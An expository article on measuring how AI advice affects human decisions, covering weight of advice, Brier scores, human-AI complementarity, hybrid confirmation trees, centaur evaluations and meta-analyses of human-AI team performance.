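# Judging AI advice by how much it improves the human's own reasoning

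## How to measure what advice does to a person's judgment

An AI adviser is a computer system that offers a person an estimate, a recommendation or an argument and leaves the decision to that person. A radiologist may use one to get a second reading of a scan, and a loan officer may use one to get a risk score. Many people now ask chatbots everyday questions about money, health and work. One way to judge such a system is to check its answers. Another is to check whether the person decides better after receiving the advice than they would have alone, on this case or on later ones. The two methods can produce different results, because people ignore some good advice and accept some bad advice, and because a person may learn from an adviser or rely on it without learning. Researchers disagree about which result should count.

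Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a person answers a question, sees advice, and answers the same question again. The first answer shows their unaided judgment and the second shows their assisted judgment. Some studies later give the person new questions without advice to measure their subsequent unaided performance.

Psychologists developed the design with human advisers. They call it the judge-advisor system and usually trace it to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). A judge makes the decision and is responsible for it, while an adviser only supplies information or a recommendation. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies of advice in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and found that more than four in five used laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment,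 participants estimate some quantities, see an anonymous peer's opinion whether they want it or not, and revise their estimates within minutes.

AI researchers have adopted the design. Baines, Dalal and colleagues, in *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), organized their review of AI advice around the questions psychologists had already asked about human advisers. In the experiment behind *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction, rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, read an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted again. The laboratory version leaves out the choice to ask for advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) ran a forecasting game with 69 people. When reaching the AI took an extra step, some participants never sought its advice, and others tried and failed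 to get it. An experiment that shows everyone the advice therefore doesn't measure the effect of having an adviser available.

### How far the advice moved the person

The standard measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person kept their first answer, 0.5 means they moved halfway to the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives a sample question about the year the Suez Canal opened. The participant's first estimate is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. If the participant settles on 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, so the weight is 20 ÷ 75, or about 0.27.

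That was also the average weight in Yaniv's first study, in which 30 students dated 15 historical events with the help of other students' estimates and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Advisers and participants knew about equally much, so an even split would have been reasonable. Yaniv and Kleinberger had named this tendency to favor one's own opinion "egocentric discounting" in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). Yaniv's explanation is that people have access to the reasons behind their own opinion but little access to those behind anyone else's.

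In 58 percent of Yaniv's trials the weight was 0.3 or less, and in 22 percent it was 0.7 or more, so an average of 0.27 does not mean that people usually move about a quarter of the way. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) therefore model the response to advice as a choice between declining it, adopting it and compromising, and estimate a weight only when people compromise. The formula is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and it gives a value outside the range from 0 to 1 when someone overshoots the advice or moves away from it, though that happened in fewer than 5 percent of Yaniv's cases. Choices between fixed options have no distance to measure, so researchers use the reliance level instead. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer, given that it differs from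 their own.

Neither number measures whether the advice helped. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so the participant who moved from 1905 to 1885 cut their error from 36 years to 16. Moving halfway to the advice would have cut it to less than two years, and adopting the advice completely would have increased it to 39. In Yaniv's studies, advice given similar weight reduced average error by very different amounts. In the first, advice with an average weight of 0.27 reduced the average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. In the third, a computer generated the advice by shifting each participant's own estimate a fixed number of years earlier or later, so half the advice pointed away from the truth. Participants gave this advice a weight of roughly 0.3, and their average error barely changed, from 65.6 years to 63.4.

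### Whether the answer got better

Accuracy is the simplest measure of quality. For questions with fixed options, it is the share of answers that are right, and for estimates, it is the average distance from the truth. Accuracy doesn't measure how sure the person was, which matters when they must decide whether to operate, bet or seek a second opinion.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches their results. If a person is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers they hold with 70 percent confidence turn out right. Calibration alone is a weak standard, because a forecaster who knows only that half of all cases end in "yes" can say "50 percent" every time and be perfectly calibrated without telling one case from another.

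The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

Researchers average the Brier score over many cases, and lower is better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Forecasting 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

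Suppose someone answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and claims to be 90 percent sure of every answer. The penalty is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one, so the average is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50 percent. If they gave the same answers with 60 percent confidence, the average would be 0.24. An adviser who brought about only that change would have improved the person's judgment, but a count of right answers would show no effect.

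These scores need a baseline. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish two standards. Augmentation means that the human with the AI does better than the human alone. Complementarity, which they call synergy, means that the two together do better than either alone. They illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent, which is complementarity. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent, which is augmentation but not complementarity.

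### Before and after, a control group, and a later test

Comparing a person's answers before and after a piece of advice shows what the advice changed on that question. The first answer must be collected before the person sees the advice. In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) had some participants date historical events before seeing an adviser's estimate and others only after seeing it. Those who saw the estimate first shifted toward it even when giving what they believed was their own independent view, a form of anchoring, which is the pull of a value seen first. They were also more confident that the adviser was right, apparently because the adviser seemed to agree with them. Guo and colleagues add that without the first answer, nobody can work out how well an ideal combination of human and AI would have done.

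In a before-and-after comparison, people give an estimate both before and after they see the advice. Koehler and Beauregard warn that asking for both may change how people use the advice. Someone who has just typed in an answer is in a different position from someone who opens a chatbot with no view at all, and the second situation is probably more common outside the laboratory.

A control group that answers the same questions without advice shows what would have happened anyway, since people may improve with practice or by taking a second look. It can also reveal benefits that the before-and-after comparison misses. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) shows how large these benefits can be. In its experiment, 189 students estimated the flying distances between European capitals. After a practice round, two groups saw an earlier participant's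 estimate before giving each second answer. A third group also answered everything twice but saw no advice.

Among the students with advice, the average error fell from 47.5 percent of the true distance on the first answer to 42.6 percent on the second. This before-and-after comparison shows a benefit of about 5 points. Comparing the advised students' second answers with the control group's, which had an error of 70.6 percent, shows a benefit of 28 points. The other 23 points were already present in the advised students' first answers. Schultze and colleagues think the students had noticed from earlier advice that their guesses ran too high or too low, and had corrected for it on each new question. The advisers in this experiment were human and, on average, much more accurate than the students. In a second experiment, on guessing the weights of objects, the least accurate adviser produced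 no such gain.

A control group that receives no advice is also useful because people's ratings of advice can suggest an effect that the advice didn't have. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a language model or another person. They rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but their donations did not differ from those of people who had received no advice.

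The remaining question is whether the person can do without the adviser. The students in the distance experiment improved on new questions, but they were still receiving advice, so their results don't show how they would have done once it stopped. Finding out requires a later test without the adviser, using new questions of the same kind and difficulty, since people may simply remember the old answers. It also requires a control group. Suppose people score 60 before working with an AI and 60 again after it is gone, while people who spent the same hours practising alone go from 60 to 66. The AI users ended up six points lower than they would have by practising alone, but without the control group the AI would seem to have had no effect.

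### Three advisers and five views

An imaginary case shows how much these measures can differ. A person answers 100 questions alone and gets 60 right. They then work with one of three advisers on questions of equal difficulty, and afterwards answer another 100 questions alone. Advisers X and Y recommend answers, while adviser Z supplies evidence and asks questions but never proposes an answer. In this example, practice alone changes nothing, and the scores are averages over many people, because luck would typically move one person's score on 100 questions by about five points.

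| | Adviser's own answers right | Person right, before | Person right, with the adviser | Person right, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser X | 90 | 60 | 78 | 58 |
| Adviser Y | 80 | 60 | 84 | 62 |
| Adviser Z | gives none | 60 | 74 | 70 |

X is the most accurate adviser. It raises the person's score by 18 points, so it achieves augmentation, but the person with X still scores 12 points lower than X alone. Y is less accurate than X, but people score highest when using it. Their 84 beats both the 60 they score alone and Y's own 80, so only Y achieves complementarity. Of the three advisers, Z leaves people with the lowest scores while they have it and the highest once it is gone. Z has no score of its own to beat, so the test for complementarity is the same as the test for augmentation. Each adviser is best on a different measure, and the dispute is over which measure to use.

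The table also doesn't show which questions the adviser gets right or why people changed their answers, two things that some researchers care about most. If X's ten errors all fall among the 40 questions that the person gets wrong alone, neither of them gets those ten right. If Y's 20 errors all fall among the 60 questions that the person gets right alone, the two never miss the same question, so Y has more to offer this person despite being less accurate. The 84 with Y would be the same whether people followed its evidence or gave in to its confident tone.

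These differences lead to five views on what to measure. Some researchers would judge the advice itself by how often it is right. Others would judge the joint decision, which is the answer the person gives with the AI's help. A third group would measure how much the advice adds to what the person already knows against a rational benchmark, the best expected result an ideal reasoner could reach from the same information. Those most concerned with skill would judge how well the person later performs without the AI. Still others would look at whether the person's mind changed through reasons and evidence they could weigh for themselves or through pressure and repetition.

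## The case for judging advice by its accuracy

The simplest of the five views is that advice is good if it turns out to be right. This is easy to test, because it takes only questions with known answers, while researchers who study the effect on people have to recruit new participants whenever a new model comes out. The result is also hard to dispute because it doesn't depend on who took part, whereas in a study of people the same advice may help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all. An adviser can't raise its score by sounding confident or flattering the user, because the score doesn't depend on convincing anyone.

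The view is most persuasive when the AI is better than the person and a wrong decision does harm. In the imaginary case above, adviser X was right on 90 questions out of 100, while people working with adviser Z, which taught them the most, were right on 74. If the questions were cancer scans, doctors working with Z would misread 16 more scans in every hundred than X would alone, and patients would be harmed for the sake of the doctors' education.

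### An AI that outscored doctors

The gap can be much larger. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. It scored 83 percent on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

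*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had described the design a year earlier. The doctor or the AI starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and releases a finding only when asked. If the published case doesn't mention a test that was ordered, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result. Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, and a 4 means the core disease is right and the patient's care would stay largely the same.

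Language models in these two roles could have distorted the scores, so Nori and colleagues had physicians check them. The physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five, usually because they found it too strict. They also reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight and concluded that none had given the diagnosis away. Because both roles were automated, the researchers could test 15 off-the-shelf models on the same cases without recruiting anyone new.

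The physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally send such puzzling cases to specialists. The test was also a simulation, so it didn't measure whether patients would have recovered. The gap was smaller in another 2026 study, in which an OpenAI model diagnosed emergency patients from their written histories. The model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of cases and physicians in 55 percent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). A 12-point gap would still matter in an emergency room, and someone who judges advice by its accuracy would want the AI's answer to count for more than the doctor's.

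### Combining answers instead of giving advice

One way to make it count is to let the AI decide. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, object that an algorithm can't bear legal or ethical responsibility for a decision, and that laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight in high-stakes uses. The usual compromise is for the AI to advise and a person to decide, but then the person has to know when to listen. Berger and colleagues would stop advising altogether. Their alternative, the hybrid confirmation tree, works like this:

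1. A person answers the question without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI answers the same question separately.
3. If the two answers match, that answer is final.
4. If they differ, a second person answers, also without advice, and that answer settles the matter.

Each final answer is one that at least one person chose independently. On a yes-or-no question, the result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person votes only when the first person and the AI disagree.

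How accurate the tree is depends on two numbers. Let h be the chance that a person is right alone, and a the chance that the AI is right. Suppose that there are only two possible answers, that both people are equally good, and that all errors are independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The tree can then arrive at the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability h·a.
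- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability h·(1−a)·h, or h²(1−a).
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1−h)·a·h.

Adding these gives:

accuracy of the tree = h·a + h²(1−a) + (1−h)·a·h

If people are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, the sum is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, which is better than either alone, so the tree achieves complementarity. If people are right 60 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent, the sum is 0.54 + 0.036 + 0.216 = 0.792. The tree is far better than a person but worse than the AI, so it achieves only augmentation.

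The two results differ because the tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. In the first example, they are right to overrule it in 9.8 percent of cases and wrong in 7.2 percent, a gain of 2.6 points over the AI alone. In the second, they are right in 3.6 percent and wrong in 14.4 percent, a loss of 10.8 points. In general, the tree beats the AI when

a < h² ÷ (h² + (1−h)²)

People who are right 70 percent of the time can therefore improve on an AI only if its accuracy is below about 84 percent. For people who are right 60 percent of the time, the limit is about 69 percent.

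### The test on ten datasets

Berger and colleagues tried the tree on data from earlier experiments, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. In those experiments, dermatologists judged skin lesions, and endoscopists classified growths filmed during colonoscopies. Other participants looked for deepfakes, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, decided whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or predicted whether offenders would be arrested again.

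The researchers simulated the tree rather than having people use it. For each case, they took the answers people had given without AI, formed every possible pair of a first and a second person, and worked out the tree's conclusion for each pair. They then compared these conclusions with the answers of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although in four of them the 95 percent interval included zero. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with an interval from 3.73 to 5.27.

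The gain came from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed, about a third of the total:

| | AI right, first person wrong (about 21 cases in 100) | AI wrong, first person right (about 13 cases in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Person who saw the advice ended up right | 34% | 80% |
| Second person in the tree was right | 71% | 47% |

People who saw advice mostly kept their own answer, which helped when the AI was wrong but made them less accurate when it was right. They adopted correct advice that contradicted their answer only about a third of the time, which is clearly under-reliance in the looser sense. In four of the datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer these rates by comparing groups.

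By rough arithmetic from these rounded averages, advice corrected about seven wrong answers in every 100 cases and made about three right ones wrong, for a net gain of about four. The tree corrected about 15 and made about seven wrong, for a net gain of about eight. Adopting the AI's answer every time would have corrected 21 and made 13 wrong, also a net gain of eight. Averaged over these datasets, the tree was therefore about as accurate as the AI alone and more accurate than people who received advice.

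The table also shows that errors were not independent, because the second person was right much less often when the AI was wrong. This suggests that many of the cases the AI got wrong were hard for people too. With the average accuracies in these data, about 69 percent for people and 77 percent for the AI, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 81 percent for the tree, but the rates in the table imply about 77 percent.

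### Why the advised people did worse

Berger and colleagues explain the result with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Here the person has to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and saying yes means following it. Let H, the hit rate, be the share of correct opposing advice that the person follows, and let F, the false alarm rate, be the share of incorrect opposing advice that they follow. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, then:

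accuracy with advice = h·a + h·(1−a)·(1−F) + (1−h)·a·H

The formula for the tree is the same except that h replaces both 1−F and H. An advised person has to be good at judging the advice, while the second person in the tree only has to be good at answering the question.

Two further numbers describe how a person handles advice:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. The value d′ measures discrimination and is 0 when people follow wrong advice as often as right advice. The value c measures bias and is positive when people lean toward rejecting advice. The pooled rates of 34 and 20 percent give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. By this measure, people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to follow either.

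People can't reach the tree's accuracy of 0.826 just by following the AI more often. They would have to get better at recognizing good advice. With h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the pooled rates give an advised accuracy of 0.754. Removing people's reluctance to follow the AI while leaving their discrimination unchanged raises this to 0.782, and even the most favorable bias gives only about 0.80.

How people could have matched the tree depends on the task. In the hotel-review data, people were right 51 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and the AI was right 87 percent of the time. Berger and colleagues calculate that people could have matched or beaten the tree on this task just by taking more advice. In the book-review data, people were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent, and only a large improvement in discrimination would have been enough to match the tree.

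Some of the original experiments also gave people explanations with the AI's answer. The tree did better than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three losses were in the hotel-review data, where the second person was little more accurate than chance.

### What the tree costs

The tree needed a second person in 20 percent of cases for expert endoscopists and in 49 percent for the hotel reviews. This makes the comparison with advice somewhat uneven, because each advised person worked alone. Some of the tree's gain may come from the second human opinion, and combining the answers of two advised people might produce part of the same gain.

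Who answers second also matters. In the datasets where the same people had answered with and without advice, the researchers sorted them by their unaided accuracy. When one of the weakest people answered first and one of the strongest broke the ties, the tree was 17 points more accurate than the weak performers were with advice. When a weak performer broke the ties, the tree did one to about three points worse than advice. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest keeping senior staff for the second position, where they would see only the disputed cases. A breast-screening clinic would have to weigh senior staff's time against the cancers caught earlier and the unnecessary follow-ups avoided.

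When the AI was wrong, the tree was right about 12 percentage points less often than advised people and 17 points less often than people without any AI. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. Whether overall accuracy is the right measure depends on how much harm each error does. Accuracy counts a missed melanoma and an unneeded biopsy as one error each, although the first may kill the patient. In all ten datasets, the tree was better than advised people at detecting the condition when it was present, but it was better at ruling the condition out in only five. A tester could give the worse error more weight, but would then have to defend the weights, and the score would be easier to dispute.

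### Whether accurate advice gets used

The larger problem for the accuracy view is that a more accurate adviser may barely change what people decide. Suppose again that people are right 70 percent of the time and respond to advice at the pooled rates. If a developer improves the AI from 80 to 90 percent accuracy, the advised person's accuracy rises only from 75.4 to 77.8 percent, about a quarter of the AI's improvement.

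The Microsoft figures have the same limitation. MAI-DxO and the physicians worked separately, so the 83 percent figure does not estimate how often a doctor would be right after consulting the system. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. As EconoTimes describes it, the study would not show what happens when a doctor reads the AI's diagnosis and disagrees. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), David Reich, the chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, raised the same issue about the emergency study. He thought the AI was quite accurate and possibly ready for use, but called it an open question how to bring it into clinical work so that care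 improves.

An accuracy score also requires a known answer. The physicians in the Microsoft test had a published diagnosis to match, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers has no known answer to check the advice against. The tree has a narrower version of this problem, since it works best when there are only two possible answers. In an open-ended diagnosis, the second doctor might name a third disease, which would leave the disagreement unresolved.

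Within its range, the tree avoids the problem of unused advice, because nobody has to understand the AI or be persuaded by it. For the same reason, the people involved learn nothing from the AI, and the method works only as long as they can answer well alone. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, a fall in human accuracy from 70 to 60 percent would lower the tree's accuracy from 82.6 to 74.4 percent, from better than the AI to worse. Long use of AI may weaken people's unaided skill. Berger and colleagues suggest that the tree could protect that skill, since people keep forming their own judgments before a machine can influence them, but they did not test this.

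## The case for judging the joint decision

A more accurate AI may barely change what people decide, so someone who cares about the decisions would measure them directly. On this view, an AI adviser is one member of a team and should be scored on the team's results.

### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best teammate

The best singles player in tennis is not necessarily the best doubles partner. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, use this comparison to introduce a simple model of teamwork. A person sees the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Solving the problem costs λ points of effort. If the person is right with probability a when working alone, they should accept the recommendation when

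AI's confidence ≥ a − λ ÷ (1 + β)

Suppose the person is always right when working alone, and half a point is deducted for effort and one point for a mistake. The threshold is then 0.75. Below it, the person ignores the AI, so the AI's accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the team.

A less accurate AI can lead to a better joint result, as an invented example of two AIs, each tested on 100 cases, shows. The first AI is fully confident on 40 cases and right on all of them. On the other 60 it is 70 percent confident and right 42 times, so its accuracy is 82 percent. The second is fully confident on 60 cases and right on all of them, but it only guesses on the other 40 and gets 20 right, so its accuracy is 80 percent. The person accepts the fully confident recommendations, which earn one point each, and solves the remaining problems, which earn half a point each because solving them takes effort.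 The total is 40 + 30 = 70 points with the first AI and 60 + 20 = 80 with the second. Both teams get every case right, so a count of correct decisions would miss the gain, which comes from saved effort.

Bansal and colleagues then trained prediction models to maximize the team's expected score instead of the model's accuracy. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, on credit, reoffending and patient deaths. On the patient data, a simple model's accuracy fell from 88.1 to 87.7 percent while the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760. The expected score is based on the model's stated probabilities, however. When the researchers counted actual right and wrong decisions, the score on the same data fell from 0.80 to 0.765, and it also fell on the other three real datasets. The user was simulated and trusted the AI's confidence completely. The paper makes a good case that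 a more accurate model can make for a worse team, but its training method did not reliably produce better teams.

Experiments with people give the argument firmer support. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning. They answered some questions alone and others in conversation with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people were right 55.5 percent of the time, GPT-4o 71 percent and Llama 39 percent. When people worked with the models, the 32-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama shrank to about six points. Both models are far behind current ones, so the gaps may be different now, but the difference in the models' own accuracy would have greatly overstated how much more these users gained from the better model.

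The same model also gave better responses to some users than to others. Riedl and Weidmann rated how much each person's messages took account of what the AI knew and needed to be told. People who did this more got better responses and performed better with the AI, though not detectably better alone. This habit may not have caused the improvement, since a well-specified request may get a better response whatever the user was thinking. Still, if the quality of the advice depends partly on who is asking, a test of the AI alone misses the user's contribution to it.

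### Centaur evaluations

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations," which test a human and an AI working together. They argue, in part, that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so benchmarks that leave people out encourage AI that replaces people.

The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, borrows a formula that economists use for factories:

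Y = f(K, L)

The team's performance is Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes the person spends. The budget can be measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. A tester would report the team's score, f(K, L), beside two baselines: the person without AI, f(0, L), and the AI without a person, f(K, 0). The tester would also report how much the team's score rises with one more minute of human time or one more token.

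Suppose a person working alone for 20 minutes scores 60, the AI alone scores 75, and the two together score 80. The AI has added 20 points to the person's score, and the person has added 5 to the AI's. If ten more minutes of the person's time would raise the joint score to 81 and doubling the computing budget would raise it to 86, a manager can compare the price of each improvement. None of these comparisons can be made from the AI's accuracy score alone.

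The results also depend on who takes part, what training they have had and what the interface lets them do, so a centaur evaluation has to specify all three. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is still preparing its own evaluations, and the proposal does not yet include evidence that its rankings of AI systems would be stable across groups of people.

The obvious obstacle is time, because recruiting people takes far longer than running a model on a list of questions. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of testing. Developers would screen every model alone, use simulated users to try out ways of working with the AI, and save real participants for systems close to release. Kulveit and colleagues concede that simulated users probably show too little of real people's biases, fatigue and variety, and would still require the final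 test with real participants. They would also score whether users learn, rely on the AI appropriately and feel in control. These scores cover more than the joint decision, since a team can decide well even if its human member learns nothing.

### What 106 experiments found

Many experiments have compared the three scores a centaur evaluation needs. Vaccaro and colleagues, whose meta-analysis supplied the bird and hotel examples above, searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper qualified if it was in English and reported an original experiment that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate the size of the difference. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes among them.

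The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

| Human and AI together, compared with | g | 95% interval |
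|---|---|---|
| The human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the human was stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

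On average, the AI achieved augmentation but not complementarity. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the pair may have done better than either alone. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and the confidence interval for their average includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

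Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognizing when the AI is wrong. As with the confirmation tree, a more accurate AI leaves the person fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

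A strong AI may also discourage people from correcting it. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive general conditions for complementarity from how often each party corrects the other. In seven clinical case studies, they found what they call a "dominance trap", in which humans corrected the AI less when it had a large advantage.

Individual results varied widely around the averages in the table, and sampling error could explain very little of that variation. Small studies tended to report larger gains over the human alone, a possible sign that journals favor large gains, so the 0.64 average may be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such sign in the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone.

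Because its search ended in June 2023, the meta-analysis covers mostly older kinds of AI and very little work with chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a version restricted to generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and update the results. By October 2026 it held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The researchers' own checks of the agents' work were small, and the newest models are missing because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers. Even so, a nearly separate set of studies on a different kind of AI shows the same pattern.

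*AutoAnalysis* also found better results against both baselines where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 meta-analysis had only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and they averaged 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The *AutoAnalysis* result is a correlation from an exploratory analysis that tested many features, so it is a reason to run experiments on dividing the work, but it doesn't prove that dividing it helps.

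### Whether people had a chance to learn

A person can't use an adviser well without some idea of when it is right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis to see whether participants could have learned this. In the typical study, people answered about 30 questions in one session, without practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback, telling people the correct answer afterwards.

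Feedback mattered most where the AI also explained its advice. The estimate against the better of the two was 0.3 in studies with both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 in studies with explanations but no feedback. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. This could account for the earlier finding that explanations made no significant difference on average, because few of the studies with explanations also gave feedback.

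The evidence for this is thin. The estimate of 0.3 comes from 24 effect sizes in four studies, and its 95 percent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero or below. For explanations without feedback, there are 148 effect sizes and the interval runs from −0.48 to −0.11. The estimated difference between the two conditions is 0.60, but its interval runs from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

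The comparison is also correlational. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues added each of the original meta-analysis's study characteristics to their model in turn, and the result had the same direction in all 12 versions. This makes some other explanations less likely, but unrecorded differences between the studies could still explain the result.

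The true benefit of feedback could also be larger than the estimate. Most studies reported one average over all questions, which mixes people's first attempts with their answers after learning. In three datasets that recorded every answer, participants followed a better-performing AI more closely over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. Berger and colleagues also cite a criticism that many experiments left out information even an ideal reasoner would have needed.

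### The no-free-lunch theorem

Feedback can teach who tends to be right when the person and the AI disagree. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that good calibration is no substitute for this knowledge.

Peng and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions on which a human and an AI each state a probability, and they assume that both are perfectly calibrated. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into an answer, without using chance or any other information about the case. They measure success by the share of answers that are right. Their requirement is weak, since the rule only has to do no worse than the less accurate of the two, whatever the cases. They prove that a rule can guarantee this only if it always follows the same party, except possibly where the other party is completely certain.

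At two hypothetical clinics with 100 patients each, a doctor and an AI both estimate the chance that each patient is ill. Every estimate is either 80 or 30 percent, and each pair of estimates is as common at one clinic as at the other.

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Actually ill at clinic A | Actually ill at clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 30% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
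| 30% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30% | 30% | 40 | 15 | 5 |

The doctor is perfectly calibrated at both clinics. At each one, the doctor gives 50 patients an 80 percent chance of being ill, and 40 of them are. The doctor gives the other 50 a 30 percent chance, and 15 of them are ill. The same is true of the AI. Working alone, either the doctor or the AI would correctly judge 75 of the 100 patients at each clinic.

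Suppose the pair follows a sensible rule and goes with whoever is more confident. An estimate of 80 percent means being 80 percent sure that the patient is ill, while 30 percent means being 70 percent sure that the patient is well, so the rule declares all 20 disputed patients ill. This is correct for all 20 at clinic B, where the pair is right about 85 patients, and wrong for all 20 at clinic A, where the pair is right about only 65, ten fewer than either would get right alone. Declaring the disputed patients well would reverse the two results. The doctor can't tell from the estimates which clinic they are in, and could find out only from a record of how past disagreements turned out.

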